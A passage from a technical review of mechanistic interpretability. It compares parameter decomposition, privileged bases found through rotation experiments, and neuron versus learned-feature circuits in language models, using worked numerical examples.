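Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix, which Bushnaq and colleagues call a subcomponent. Given an input $x$, it computes the number $v_c^\top x$ and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output. Δ is the part of the original matrix that the subcomponents don't account for. A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

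For example, let the layer after the two neurons have two units, one that receives their sum and one that receives their difference. Its weight matrix splits into two subcomponents:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

On the input (3, 3), the output is (6, 0). The first subcomponent produces all of it, because the second computes 3 − 3 = 0. On (2, −2), only the second contributes. Splitting the matrix by neuron also gives two rank-one parts, but on (3, 3) they contribute (3, 3) and (3, −3), so both are needed to get the right output. The two splits sum to the same weights, but the split into subcomponents needs only one part for each of these inputs, while the split by neuron needs two.

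VPD makes four demands on a decomposition:

- It must be faithful to the parameters, so the parts must sum to the original weights. Δ guarantees this, and a penalty keeps Δ small.
- It must be minimal, so any one input should need as few parts as possible.
- It must be mechanistically faithful, which means that every set of parts that includes the necessary ones should give the original output.
- Its parts must be simple. Otherwise the whole network could count as one component, and nobody would have explained anything.

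To find the necessary parts, researchers train a second network that gives each subcomponent a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, at every token. A value of 1 means that removing the subcomponent would change the output, and a value of 0 means that it should be possible to remove all or any fraction of it. VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

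A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Training lowers the values of g while keeping the KL divergence between the masked network's predictions and the original's small. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

Testing every combination of masks is impossible. SPD drew r at random, but random draws rarely include the worst combinations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained only with random masks, a deliberate search could still find permitted masks that made the predictions worse than random. VPD therefore adds adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser searches for the values of r that do the most damage and training adjusts the subcomponents to withstand them.

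Limiting each subcomponent to rank one meets part of the demand for simplicity. VPD also penalises a subcomponent that is important at s tokens in proportion to s log₂(1 + s), which grows slightly faster than s. With a proportionality constant of 1, the penalty is about 284 for one subcomponent that is important at 50 tokens, but about 235 in total for two that are important at 25 tokens each. The penalty therefore favours separating two unrelated mechanisms that happen to fit in one rank-one matrix.

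### One invented component for every input

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the third demand with a counterexample. In it, each input x in the training data has its own component, which produces the network's output on x by itself and is declared important only on x. One more component, never important, makes the sum equal the real weights. This decomposition reproduces every output exactly with one component per input, but anyone who knew the outputs could construct it without looking inside the network. It is a lookup table of the training data, so it doesn't explain how the network works.

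For example, a network might have a single weight of 2 and receive the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The three invented components each have a weight of 2 and the leftover component has a weight of −4, so the sum is 2 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 2. The correct output for the input 1 is 2.

| Components left on | Total weight | Output on the input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | 2 |
| The component for 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The components for 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
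| The component for 1 and the leftover | −2 | −2 |

The lookup table would pass a test that removed all the supposedly unnecessary components together. It fails VPD's test because removing only some of them gives the wrong answer. The correct decomposition has a single component of weight 2, which every input needs, and it passes. Both decompositions use one component per input, so counting active components cannot distinguish them.

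An SAE dictionary that memorises its data has the same fault, which shows up in the number of bits needed to send the dictionary. A full bit count would also reveal the fault in this lookup table, because the table needs a new component for every input. VPD instead rules out the table based on what happens when someone changes the network, without measuring the length of the list of components.

The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components accounts for the output on $x_1$ and another for the output on $x_2$, the two sets together should give the right output on both. In the lookup table, combining the components for 1 and 2 gives a weight of 4, which is wrong for both inputs.

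Taken to the limit, however, the demand would reject decompositions that seem right. Suppose a network in superposition contains 10,000 idle circuits, each of which adds an error of +0.001 or −0.001 at random. The errors mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.1. A mask that removed only the circuits with negative errors would leave a total of about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to call those circuits necessary, so in their evaluations the search must use the same masks for a whole batch of inputs, which prevents it from fitting the noise on any one input. They have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which removals researchers would realistically make, and on which inputs, so the choice of units would depend partly on the researcher's purposes.

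### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tried VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile, a large text dataset. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Training left about 10,000 of these in use, and the average token needed 205.

The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.72 with all the subcomponents but without Δ, to 2.84 with random masks, and to 2.94 with only the subcomponents of nonzero importance. The last increase is larger than it looks, because the original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

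For comparison, they replaced all four MLPs with transcoders. Under the usual training methods, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP or active parameters. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output. When they trained the transcoders with the same objective as VPD, VPD no longer did better. The best transcoders with 16 active latents per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

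Those transcoders did well only when each received its input from the original model, as in training. When each received the slightly wrong output of the transcoders before it, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 in every arrangement tested. This is reasonable evidence that VPD follows the original computation more closely, even where a transcoder predicts better.

VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders use nearly all of any extra latents. In a second test, 57% of the latents in a small transcoder dictionary had more than one close match in a dictionary eight times as large. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one close match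 in the largest. This is weaker evidence, because subcomponents from separate VPD runs often don't resemble each other much, so multiple matches would be rare even if splitting occurred.

The method also applies to attention. An attention layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, which are the architecture's own units. In one layer, a pair of subcomponents that is active on nearly every token directs attention towards recent tokens in several heads at once, including the one that an ordinary analysis would identify as responsible. If that is right, an individual head is too small a unit for describing this behaviour.

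The main weakness is in the third demand. The divergence from the original model grows quickly as the search for harmful masks takes more steps:

| Steps in the search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that treated all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary as equally likely would have a divergence of at most about 10.8. So removing certain combinations of the subcomponents that VPD labels unnecessary ruins the model. Bushnaq and colleagues think a decomposition could be much more robust than this one, though they don't want complete robustness.

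Another drawback is the size of the network that estimates causal importance. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The description leaves out this network, as it does an SAE's encoder, because a reader needs only the list of important subcomponents. But the list doesn't explain why a given input needs those subcomponents.

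Other groups have had poor results using VPD on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one matrix from each of three models. They then showed a language model several texts on which one subcomponent was active and one text on which a different subcomponent was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. VPD's subcomponents scored 37% on GPT-2 small, 20% on Gemma-2-2B and 22% on Qwen-3-8B. VPD is sensitive to its settings, so poor tuning could be part of the reason, but a variant with an extra training signal and an automatically adjusted sparsity penalty did little better. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, also found that the original VPD could not reproduce single matrices accurately enough for their comparison.

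Cao and colleagues object that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone don't determine which parts the model uses on real inputs. Their alternative, ASPD, trains one sparse list of latents both to reconstruct activations and to switch parts of the weights on and off. Its parts scored 62% on Gemma and 57% on Qwen. They also show that a transcoder fits the same mathematical form, with each latent's encoder direction as $v_c$ and its decoder direction as $u_c$.

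So the line between describing activations and describing parameters is not very sharp. But ASPD does not require the parts to sum to the original weights, or the unnecessary ones to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues dropped both requirements after finding that they had mixed or harmful effects on their measures. ASPD's parts are easier to label, but its training objective does not rule out the kind of mismatch that the lookup table showed.

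### Which description should be short

Bushnaq and colleagues discuss what kind of description interpretability should minimise. SAEs are designed to give short descriptions of activations, listing the active latents and their values, whereas VPD is designed to give short descriptions of the parameters that matter on each input, listing the important subcomponents and what they contain. Researchers ultimately want a short description of the forward pass, meaning all the steps, including the nonlinear ones, that turn an input into an output. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the length of the parameter description is only a proxy for the length of this description.

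A list of active subcomponents doesn't show how they interact. Suppose one subcomponent sends 2 to a ReLU neuron and another sends −3. The neuron's activation is 0, whereas the first subcomponent alone would have produced 2. When many subcomponents feed into many neurons, describing these interactions could take up most of the explanation. Two decompositions with equally short lists could therefore need explanations of very different lengths. The graphs that Bushnaq and colleagues draw from their subcomponents show how strongly one part influences another, but they don't contain enough information to calculate the model's output.

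Rank is an imperfect measure of simplicity too. In one theoretical network, 64 circuits fit into layers of width 21, with only one circuit active at a time. The weights of each group of eight circuits add up to a rank-one matrix. A decomposition into eight subcomponents would therefore look minimal, even though each subcomponent contains eight mechanisms. There were signs of the same problem in practice, where some subcomponents did one job when $v_c^\top x$ was positive and an unrelated job when it was negative.

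The frequency penalty is meant to break up such combinations, and counting bits partly justifies it. A small error in a subcomponent's weights does harm every time the model uses it, so frequently used subcomponents must be stored more precisely. If the harm grows with the square of the error, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit of precision. But Bushnaq and colleagues chose the penalty largely because it worked in experiments. They have no reason to think their proxies are the best ones, and they say a principled, general measure of a subcomponent's computational simplicity is still missing.

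A short list may also leave out mechanisms the network contains. If either of two mechanisms is enough to do the same job, the minimality requirement favours marking one as unnecessary. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) trained a toy network to copy a number through either of two attention layers, and their version of the method missed many of the duplicate parts.

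Describing weights removes an arbitrary choice that affects SAEs, the scale of the activations. Stretching a layer's activations by a matrix A, while the next weights cancel the stretch, can change which dictionary an SAE learns. In VPD, each subcomponent $u_c v_c^\top$ of those next weights becomes $u_c v_c^\top A^{-1}$, which still has rank one and adds the same vector to the output because $v_c^\top A^{-1}Ax = v_c^\top x$. The masks therefore have the same effects, so the ranking of decompositions doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, apart from the small penalty on Δ.

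### Rank, clustering and data

Bushnaq and colleagues say that parameter decomposition assumes less about a network's computations than other methods. It still assumes that the network is modular, so that different inputs use different parts. Three further choices affect which units it finds.

The first is the use of rank-one parts. Some mechanisms have a higher rank, and then the division into subcomponents can be arbitrary. A matrix that passes both neurons through unchanged is the sum of one part for each neuron, but it is also the sum of one part for each diagonal:

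$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the activations are spread over the whole plane, nearly every input needs both parts in either version, so VPD gives no basis for choosing between them.

Yan and colleagues measure the size of a part by counting its connections instead of using its rank, and look for parts that read from and write to only a few coordinates. By their count, a part that reads (1, 1) is twice as large on the input side as one that reads a single neuron, although both have rank one. When a part reads from the residual stream, the count also depends on the orientation of the axes, which have no special status there.

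The second choice is a constant used for clustering. To join subcomponents into full components, which may span several matrices, Bushnaq and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_i s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i)$$

where k is the number of components, $s_i$ is the number of tokens at which component i is important, and $r_i$ is its total rank. The first term is the number of bits needed to name a component to someone who already has the full list. The second represents the cost of sending the component's contents to someone who wants to understand one input and has no list. The constant α sets how much the second reader matters relative to the first.

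For two equally frequent rank-one subcomponents, merging lowers the total if

$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

where q is the proportion of one's important tokens at which the other is important too. With 10,000 components and α = 1, the two should merge if they coincide more than 13% of the time. With α = 10 the threshold is 60%, and with α = 50 it is 88%. So a description-length rule does choose the components here, but only after someone has picked α. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune it carefully, and they mostly worked with the unclustered subcomponents, which they found clear enough.

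The third choice is the data. Return to the case where the next unit takes its input from the first neuron alone, so that its weights are (1, 0). These could be one subcomponent, or the sum of two halves, (½, ½) and (½, −½). On the four original inputs, which all lie on the diagonals, either version needs one subcomponent at a time and passes every ablation test. The frequency penalty then favours the two halves. Adding the input (5, 1), which lies on neither diagonal and needs both halves, reverses the result. With the two penalties weighted as Bushnaq and colleagues weight them, the totals are:

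| Inputs | One subcomponent | Two halves |
|---|---|---|
| The four on the diagonals | 8.64 | 7.17 |
| The same four and (5, 1) | 11.46 | 12.00 |

The weights are the same in both rows. With the first set of inputs, VPD's penalties favour the diagonals even though the next unit reads only one neuron. Chughtai and Bushnaq made much the same complaint about activations.

The effect is large in a real model. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the four-layer model again, looking only for the parts that process two short prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". They found 77 subcomponents, whereas the same prompts activate 1,708 in the decomposition based on the full training data. The number is smaller partly because subcomponents that are always active together on the chosen prompts can merge. Vigouroux and Sharkey conclude that researchers must choose data that separates the components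 at the level of detail they want, which leaves the size of the units partly up to the researcher.

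## Does a trained network single out its own basis?

Researchers still had to choose the data and the constants in parameter decomposition. They would have less to choose if training lined up a network's meaningful properties with particular axes. Training would then determine the unit of description, and researchers could count active neurons without first justifying neurons as the unit. ReLU allows features to line up with the neurons but doesn't force them to, so researchers have to test whether they do. Most of these tests involve rotating a layer's activations and measuring what changes.

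The experiments bear on three different claims about a basis. A basis is special if the network or its training treats its axes differently from other axes. It is interpretable if its axes match properties people can recognise. It is the right unit of description if an account of the computation in that basis is better than accounts in other units. Evidence for one claim is often cited as evidence for another.

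### Random directions in image networks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the images that most strongly activated a single unit and those whose activation vectors reached furthest along a random direction. They used a network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The images for a random direction looked as closely related as the images for a unit. For example, one unit preferred digits with a diagonal stroke, and one random direction preferred digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units. They judged the images by eye and did not count how often units and random directions looked meaningful.

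Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a list of 1,197 labelled visual concepts instead, including objects, parts, textures and colours. They marked the image regions M where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared them with the regions L that people had labelled with a concept:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}$$

The score is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counted as a detector for its best concept if the score was above 0.04, and a layer's total was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

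"Network Dissection" applied a random rotation $Q$ to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, in a network trained to classify scenes. The number of distinct concepts matched by individual units fell by 80%, and it fell gradually as the rotation increased. The next layer can undo the rotation by multiplying by $Q^\top$, which leaves the classifications exactly the same, so the fall can't be due to lost information.

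Both results could be right, because the top few images for a direction can look coherent even when the direction mixes properties. Suppose one unit responds to 1,000 images of dogs and another to 1,000 images of wheels, with no image in both sets, and each unit's activations are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Along the direction (0.8, 0.6), dog images reach 8 and wheel images reach only 6, so the top images all show dogs.

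| Axis | Top 10 images | Top 1,000 images | Overlap with "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog unit | 10 dogs | 1,000 dogs | 1.00 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 10 dogs | 571 dogs, 429 wheels | 0.40 |

A viewer who sees ten images would rate the two axes equally, although their overlap scores differ. A random direction in a real layer mixes hundreds of units, so the effect is probably weaker there. But there are only ten digits, so the top images in almost any direction are likely to resemble each other.

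The two measures also differ in which concepts count. Someone judging by eye may accept any pattern they think of after seeing the images, so few axes fail. Bau and colleagues' list includes only concepts that have an English word and that someone had labelled in their images. As they point out, a unit scores badly if it matches a recognisable concept that isn't on the list. Their result therefore shows that the units match this vocabulary much better than random directions do. Some of the rotated axes may have matched properties nobody had labelled.

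### Agreement between separately trained networks

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) ran a test that needs no list of concepts. They took a small image network with 92% accuracy, randomly rotated one layer's values just before the nonlinear function, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. They then repeated this for each following layer in turn.

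Rotating before the nonlinear function can destroy information. For example, ReLU leaves (1, 2) and (1, 3) unchanged, but a quarter turn sends them to (−2, 1) and (−3, 1), and ReLU then turns both into (0, 1). In the real network, retraining could not repair the damage, and the error rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. So the axes of these layers are special in a strong sense, because the network performs much worse when the nonlinear function acts along other axes.

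Another network wouldn't necessarily arrive at the same axes. Brown and colleagues also compared networks trained from different random starting weights, pairing their neurons to make the activations agree as closely as possible. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed the agreement. In all but the narrowest networks, it was lower than the agreement between two untrained networks. They concluded that there is no unique basis, although sharing just two frozen early blocks between networks raised the agreement considerably.

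Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a similar measure. For layers of equal size, their score is the average correlation between neurons after the best one-to-one matching. For layers of unequal size, a neuron may divide its match among several others. If two networks each have one neuron for property a and one for an uncorrelated property b, their score is 1. Rotating one network by 45 degrees lowers each neuron's correlation with its best match, and therefore the score, to about 0.71, while measures that ignore rotation would still give 1.

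Khosla and Williams compared image networks with different starting weights, different architectures and different training images. In every comparison, the score was highest in the networks' own axes and fell steadily as they rotated one network's axes. This held in early and late layers.

The two papers disagree mainly because they use different baselines. Two trained networks can agree better in their own axes than in rotated ones and still agree less than two untrained networks, whose neurons may mostly respond to simple features such as brightness. The rotated baseline is more informative about the basis because only the axes change. It shows that the trained networks' bases are more similar than chance but far from identical.

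Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a result in *Contravariance Theory* that would explain such agreement. It applies to two networks whose vectors are related by a linear map (plus a constant) both before a ReLU layer and before the next one. As an input changes gradually, a neuron's effect on the next layer has a kink where ReLU switches the neuron on. Linear maps can't create or remove kinks, so the other network must have a neuron that switches on at the same point. The two neurons must then be the same up to scale.

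The argument covers only neurons that the task uses, meaning that they switch on for some inputs and not for others, and that the next layer reads them. If solving the task requires at least m of a layer's d neurons, then

$$\text{fraction of neurons matched} \ge \frac{m}{d}$$

so a task that requires 600 of 1,000 neurons guarantees that at least 60% match. Nobody has measured m for a large network. Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d to be moderate or high in practice, but that is a guess based partly on the fact that larger models keep improving. In transformers their result holds inside the MLPs, and in a modified form for attention, but not in the residual stream. They use this to reinterpret a 2025 study by Kapoor and colleagues that found little sign of shared axes in vision transformers, because that study compared residual-stream coordinates.

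The theorem is about whether networks share axes. Two networks could share a neuron that responds to both French text and closing brackets.

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the shared axes help performance. They trained 180 image networks, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. At every layer, the matching networks classified images more accurately, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. However, the matching score also rises when two networks carry similar information overall, so a network rewarded for avoiding the reference may have lost useful information as well as useful axes. Rewarding networks for matching a rotated copy of the reference would separate the two explanations.

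### Brain recordings

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) examined several kinds of neural recording and found that representational axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. There would be no reason to expect this agreement if the axes were arbitrary. The axes also required fewer active neurons and less wiring than alternatives. Faces and food have no evolutionary importance for artificial networks, so the biological importance of such categories is unlikely to be the only reason for the agreement.

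Khosla and Williams (2023) compared networks with brain scans of four people looking at 1,000 images. The axes of the scan data are voxels, small volumes of tissue that each contain a great many cells, so a match doesn't establish anything about single neurons.

Brains might have more meaningful axes than language models. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that biological constraints can shape single-neuron responses so closely that the responses reveal the brain's algorithm. A language model trained without those constraints may not develop the same alignment between its neurons and its algorithm.

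### Axes created by the optimiser

The residual stream is a useful test case because the architecture gives its coordinates no special role. But in trained models, a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examines these outliers in a language model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded the paper's threshold for an outlier.

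They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. If μ is the mean of the coordinates $x_i$ of one activation vector, then

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{mean of }(x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\text{mean of }(x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

Numbers with a bell-shaped distribution have a kurtosis of 3. Suppose 99 coordinates have typical sizes around 1 and one coordinate is 20. The kurtosis is then about 63. A random rotation spreads the 20 across all hundred coordinates, at roughly 2 each, and brings the kurtosis back to about 3. The same thing happened when Elhage and colleagues rotated the real activations. (A high value shows that the axes are special, but a value of 3 doesn't show that they aren't.)

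They ruled out the model's normalisation step as the cause, because the outliers remained when they replaced it with one that works identically in every basis. They also ruled out rounding errors, because rotating the whole trained model barely changed its loss. They then trained models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. These models performed as well as the ordinary one, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. This left the Adam optimiser as the most likely cause.

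Language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's size. On the first step, this makes every coordinate change by about the same amount. If the gradient is (3, 1), plain gradient descent changes the two coordinates in the ratio 3 to 1, and Adam changes them equally. In coordinates along the unit vectors in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the same gradient is about (2.83, 1.41). Adam again changes both coordinates equally, which changes only the first of the original coordinates. The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on this choice of coordinates, unlike that of plain gradient descent.

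Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this directly by training the same 12-million-parameter model with both methods. With Adam, the kurtosis ended more than 100 above the bell-curve value. With gradient descent (plus momentum) it stayed close to that value throughout, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found a similar pattern in a larger model:

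| Optimiser | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 140 |
| RMSProp, which also rescales each coordinate | 70 |
| Gradient descent | about 3 |

Their model trained with gradient descent also predicted text worse, so they built a version of Adam that does its rescaling in randomly rotated coordinates. This version removed the outliers without reducing performance, which is strong evidence that the optimiser creates these axes and that the model can perform as well without them.

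The choice of coordinates can still affect what a network learns. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function. One network in each pair had rotated query and key weights, which determine where attention goes. Under gradient descent, the two networks remained equivalent up to rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space, though some structured rotations did no harm. Adam therefore benefits from some of the axes in which the weights are stored, but the experiments on the residual stream found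 no such benefit there.

It's unclear whether the outlier coordinates mean anything. The same coordinates are large for any text, and Kaul and colleagues suspect that they don't correspond to any meaningful feature. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that SAE latents line up with these coordinates.

That alignment wouldn't prove that the coordinates are meaningful, because Adam makes the values along these axes unusually large, and the best SAE dictionary depends on the scale of the axes. It doesn't depend on their orientation. The SAE's constant term can absorb an outlier that never changes, but not one that varies.

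### Neurons in language models

There is less evidence for the MLP activations of language models, where the case for neurons is strongest. According to Yamins and Nayebi, Wu and colleagues found in 2020 that different language models could have similar representations overall even when their individual neurons differed. That study covered much older models, so similar tests on current MLPs would be more informative.

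Arora and colleagues compared the coordinates of MLP activations, which are neurons in the strict sense, with those of MLP outputs. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, for example continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". Circuits made of activation coordinates were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits made of output coordinates. The difference was similar in a smaller Gemma model.

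The outputs are a linear function of the activations, so the comparison somewhat resembles a rotation experiment. The large difference suggests that the neuron axes are special. But the down-projection also changes the number of coordinates and can discard information, so rotating the activations themselves would be a cleaner test.

The neurons in these circuits are only partly interpretable. One responds to plural nouns in several languages, which makes sense for the task. Another is positive for the English word "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns.

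Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split such neurons into several directions. They express a neuron's weights as scores for every token in the model's vocabulary, and look for rotations of the weights that give these scores a high kurtosis, so that a few tokens stand out. Removing one direction could stop the neuron from responding to particular inputs, or from promoting a particular concept, while leaving its other functions in place. If that holds up widely, the neuron would still be special, but often too large a unit to have a single meaning.

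### What further rotation experiments could establish

There is good evidence that neuron axes are special in image networks, and there are theoretical reasons to expect the same inside a transformer's MLPs. The residual stream can also have special axes, but these depend on the optimiser, and a model can work without them. An axis can therefore be special without being a good unit of description.

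The evidence on interpretability comes from one image network, whose units match named concepts much better than random directions do. The experiment is worth repeating on the MLPs of a current language model. People or models could write their own descriptions of each unit or direction and test them on new text, so that the result doesn't depend on a fixed list of concepts.

None of these experiments shows that neurons are the right units, because random directions are a weak baseline. Neurons could outperform every random rotation and still do worse than a learned dictionary or a set of parameter components. A fair test would compare all of them on the same layer by how well they predict the effects of changes to the network that weren't used to choose the units.

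Researchers could first try this on a model where they know more about the answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes language models that allow only a few neurons in each MLP to be active at once, so most neurons each respond to a single recognisable thing. Researchers could rotate the recorded activations, hide the rotation, and see whether minimising description length recovers the original neurons. Success would show that a simplicity principle can find a network's own basis when the network has a clear one. They could then gradually relax the sparsity limit to test whether this still works in networks more like ordinary ones.

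## Do neurons or learned features give the shorter and clearer account?

An account of a behaviour is short if it uses few parts and clear if those parts are easy to describe. Until recently, learned features seemed to give shorter and clearer accounts than neurons.

### Why features became the standard choice

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. One neuron in such a model was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, whereas separate features represented subjects such as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person who scored both without knowing which were which gave the features much higher scores. The features also did better on an automated test, in which one language model wrote a short description of each unit and another used it to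 predict the unit's activations.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026; first published in 2024) repeated the automated test on a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Again, 100 random features were easier to interpret than 100 random MLP neurons.

These ratings cover one unit at a time, so they don't measure the length of the whole account. Labelling 4,000 features takes about as many labels as labelling 512 neurons that have eight meanings each.

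Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) presented evidence in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that features also give shorter accounts. They looked for the parts of Pythia-70M, a small language model, that make a verb agree with its subject. Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Crowdworkers also rated the features as more interpretable.

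In that comparison, the feature circuits could include "error nodes", each containing everything an SAE failed to reconstruct at one place in the network. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that one can't fairly compare such a node with a neuron. They also used "neuron" for any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, including those where no nonlinear function acts.

### The same task with different neurons

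Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundred times larger, with four kinds of sentence:

| Task | Start of the sentence | Correct next word |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

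Each sentence was paired with a version in which the relevant noun changed between singular and plural. For each task, 300 pairs were used to find a circuit and 40 others to test it. The model's preference, m, was measured as its score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form.

To test a circuit C, they fixed every node outside it at its average activation and measured m again. If M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every node fixed at its average, then

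$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Completeness has the same formula, except that the nodes inside the circuit are fixed and the rest work normally. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5 for the whole model and 1 with every node fixed. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If fixing the circuit leaves 1.2, its completeness is 0.05, so hardly any of the preference remains without it.

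There are too many possible circuits to test them all, so Arora and colleagues estimated each node's importance, ranked the nodes and kept the top k. A poor ranking makes a unit of description look worse than it is, because the circuit has to include many useless nodes ranked above the useful ones.

They first ranked nodes with integrated gradients, as Marks and colleagues had. This method moves a node's activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the partner sentence, and averages the effect on m. It produced the hundredfold difference in size between circuits of MLP activations and those of MLP outputs. The activation circuits were nearly as small as circuits of SAE latents. The SAEs came from a public collection and had eight latents for every coordinate of the model's vectors.

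A different ranking method, relevance patching (RelP), closed the remaining gap. RelP replaces each nonlinear function with a linear one that gives the same output on the current input, and it needs only one gradient calculation. Llama's nonlinear function multiplies its input x by a number σ(x) between 0 and 1. At x = 2, σ(x) is about 0.88. RelP holds that number constant, so it credits the input with 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, which is exactly the function's output. The ordinary slope is 1.09, which would credit the input with 2.18, more than the output. Arora and colleagues used these approximations only for ranking and tested the circuits on the original model. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP improved the circuits made from MLP-output SAEs only slightly.

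The results held when the ranking method saw only the original sentences, not their partners, which matters because ordinary text doesn't come in matched pairs. For Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, however, Arora and colleagues say only that activation circuits are competitive with SAE circuits or approach them. Making the Gemma SAEs four times wider had little effect on circuit size.

The earlier conclusion therefore depended on which coordinates counted as neurons and on how researchers estimated importance. The choice of coordinates probably mattered more. *RelP* (2025) applied the better ranking method to Pythia-70M, following Marks and colleagues' set-up, and still needed about 1,500 neurons, compared with 100 features. Features may still have a real advantage in very small models, and only a strict comparison in Pythia-70M itself could rule this out.

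In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used strict neurons and RelP to study Pythia-1b, a larger model in the same family. They found that 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the agreement signal in sentences with subjects like "The keys to the cabinet". The circuit also worked for other sentence structures and for sentences from Wikipedia.

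They also followed the model through training. It had learned agreement by step 2,000, but the number of neurons needed for half of the effect at the subject noun was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. So the length of an account based on neurons can halve or nearly double while the behaviour stays much the same.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Agreement is a simple behaviour, so Arora and colleagues also tried two-step questions, such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. Researchers at Anthropic had already traced this example in a different model using cross-layer transcoders, a kind of learned dictionary whose latents can write to several later layers.

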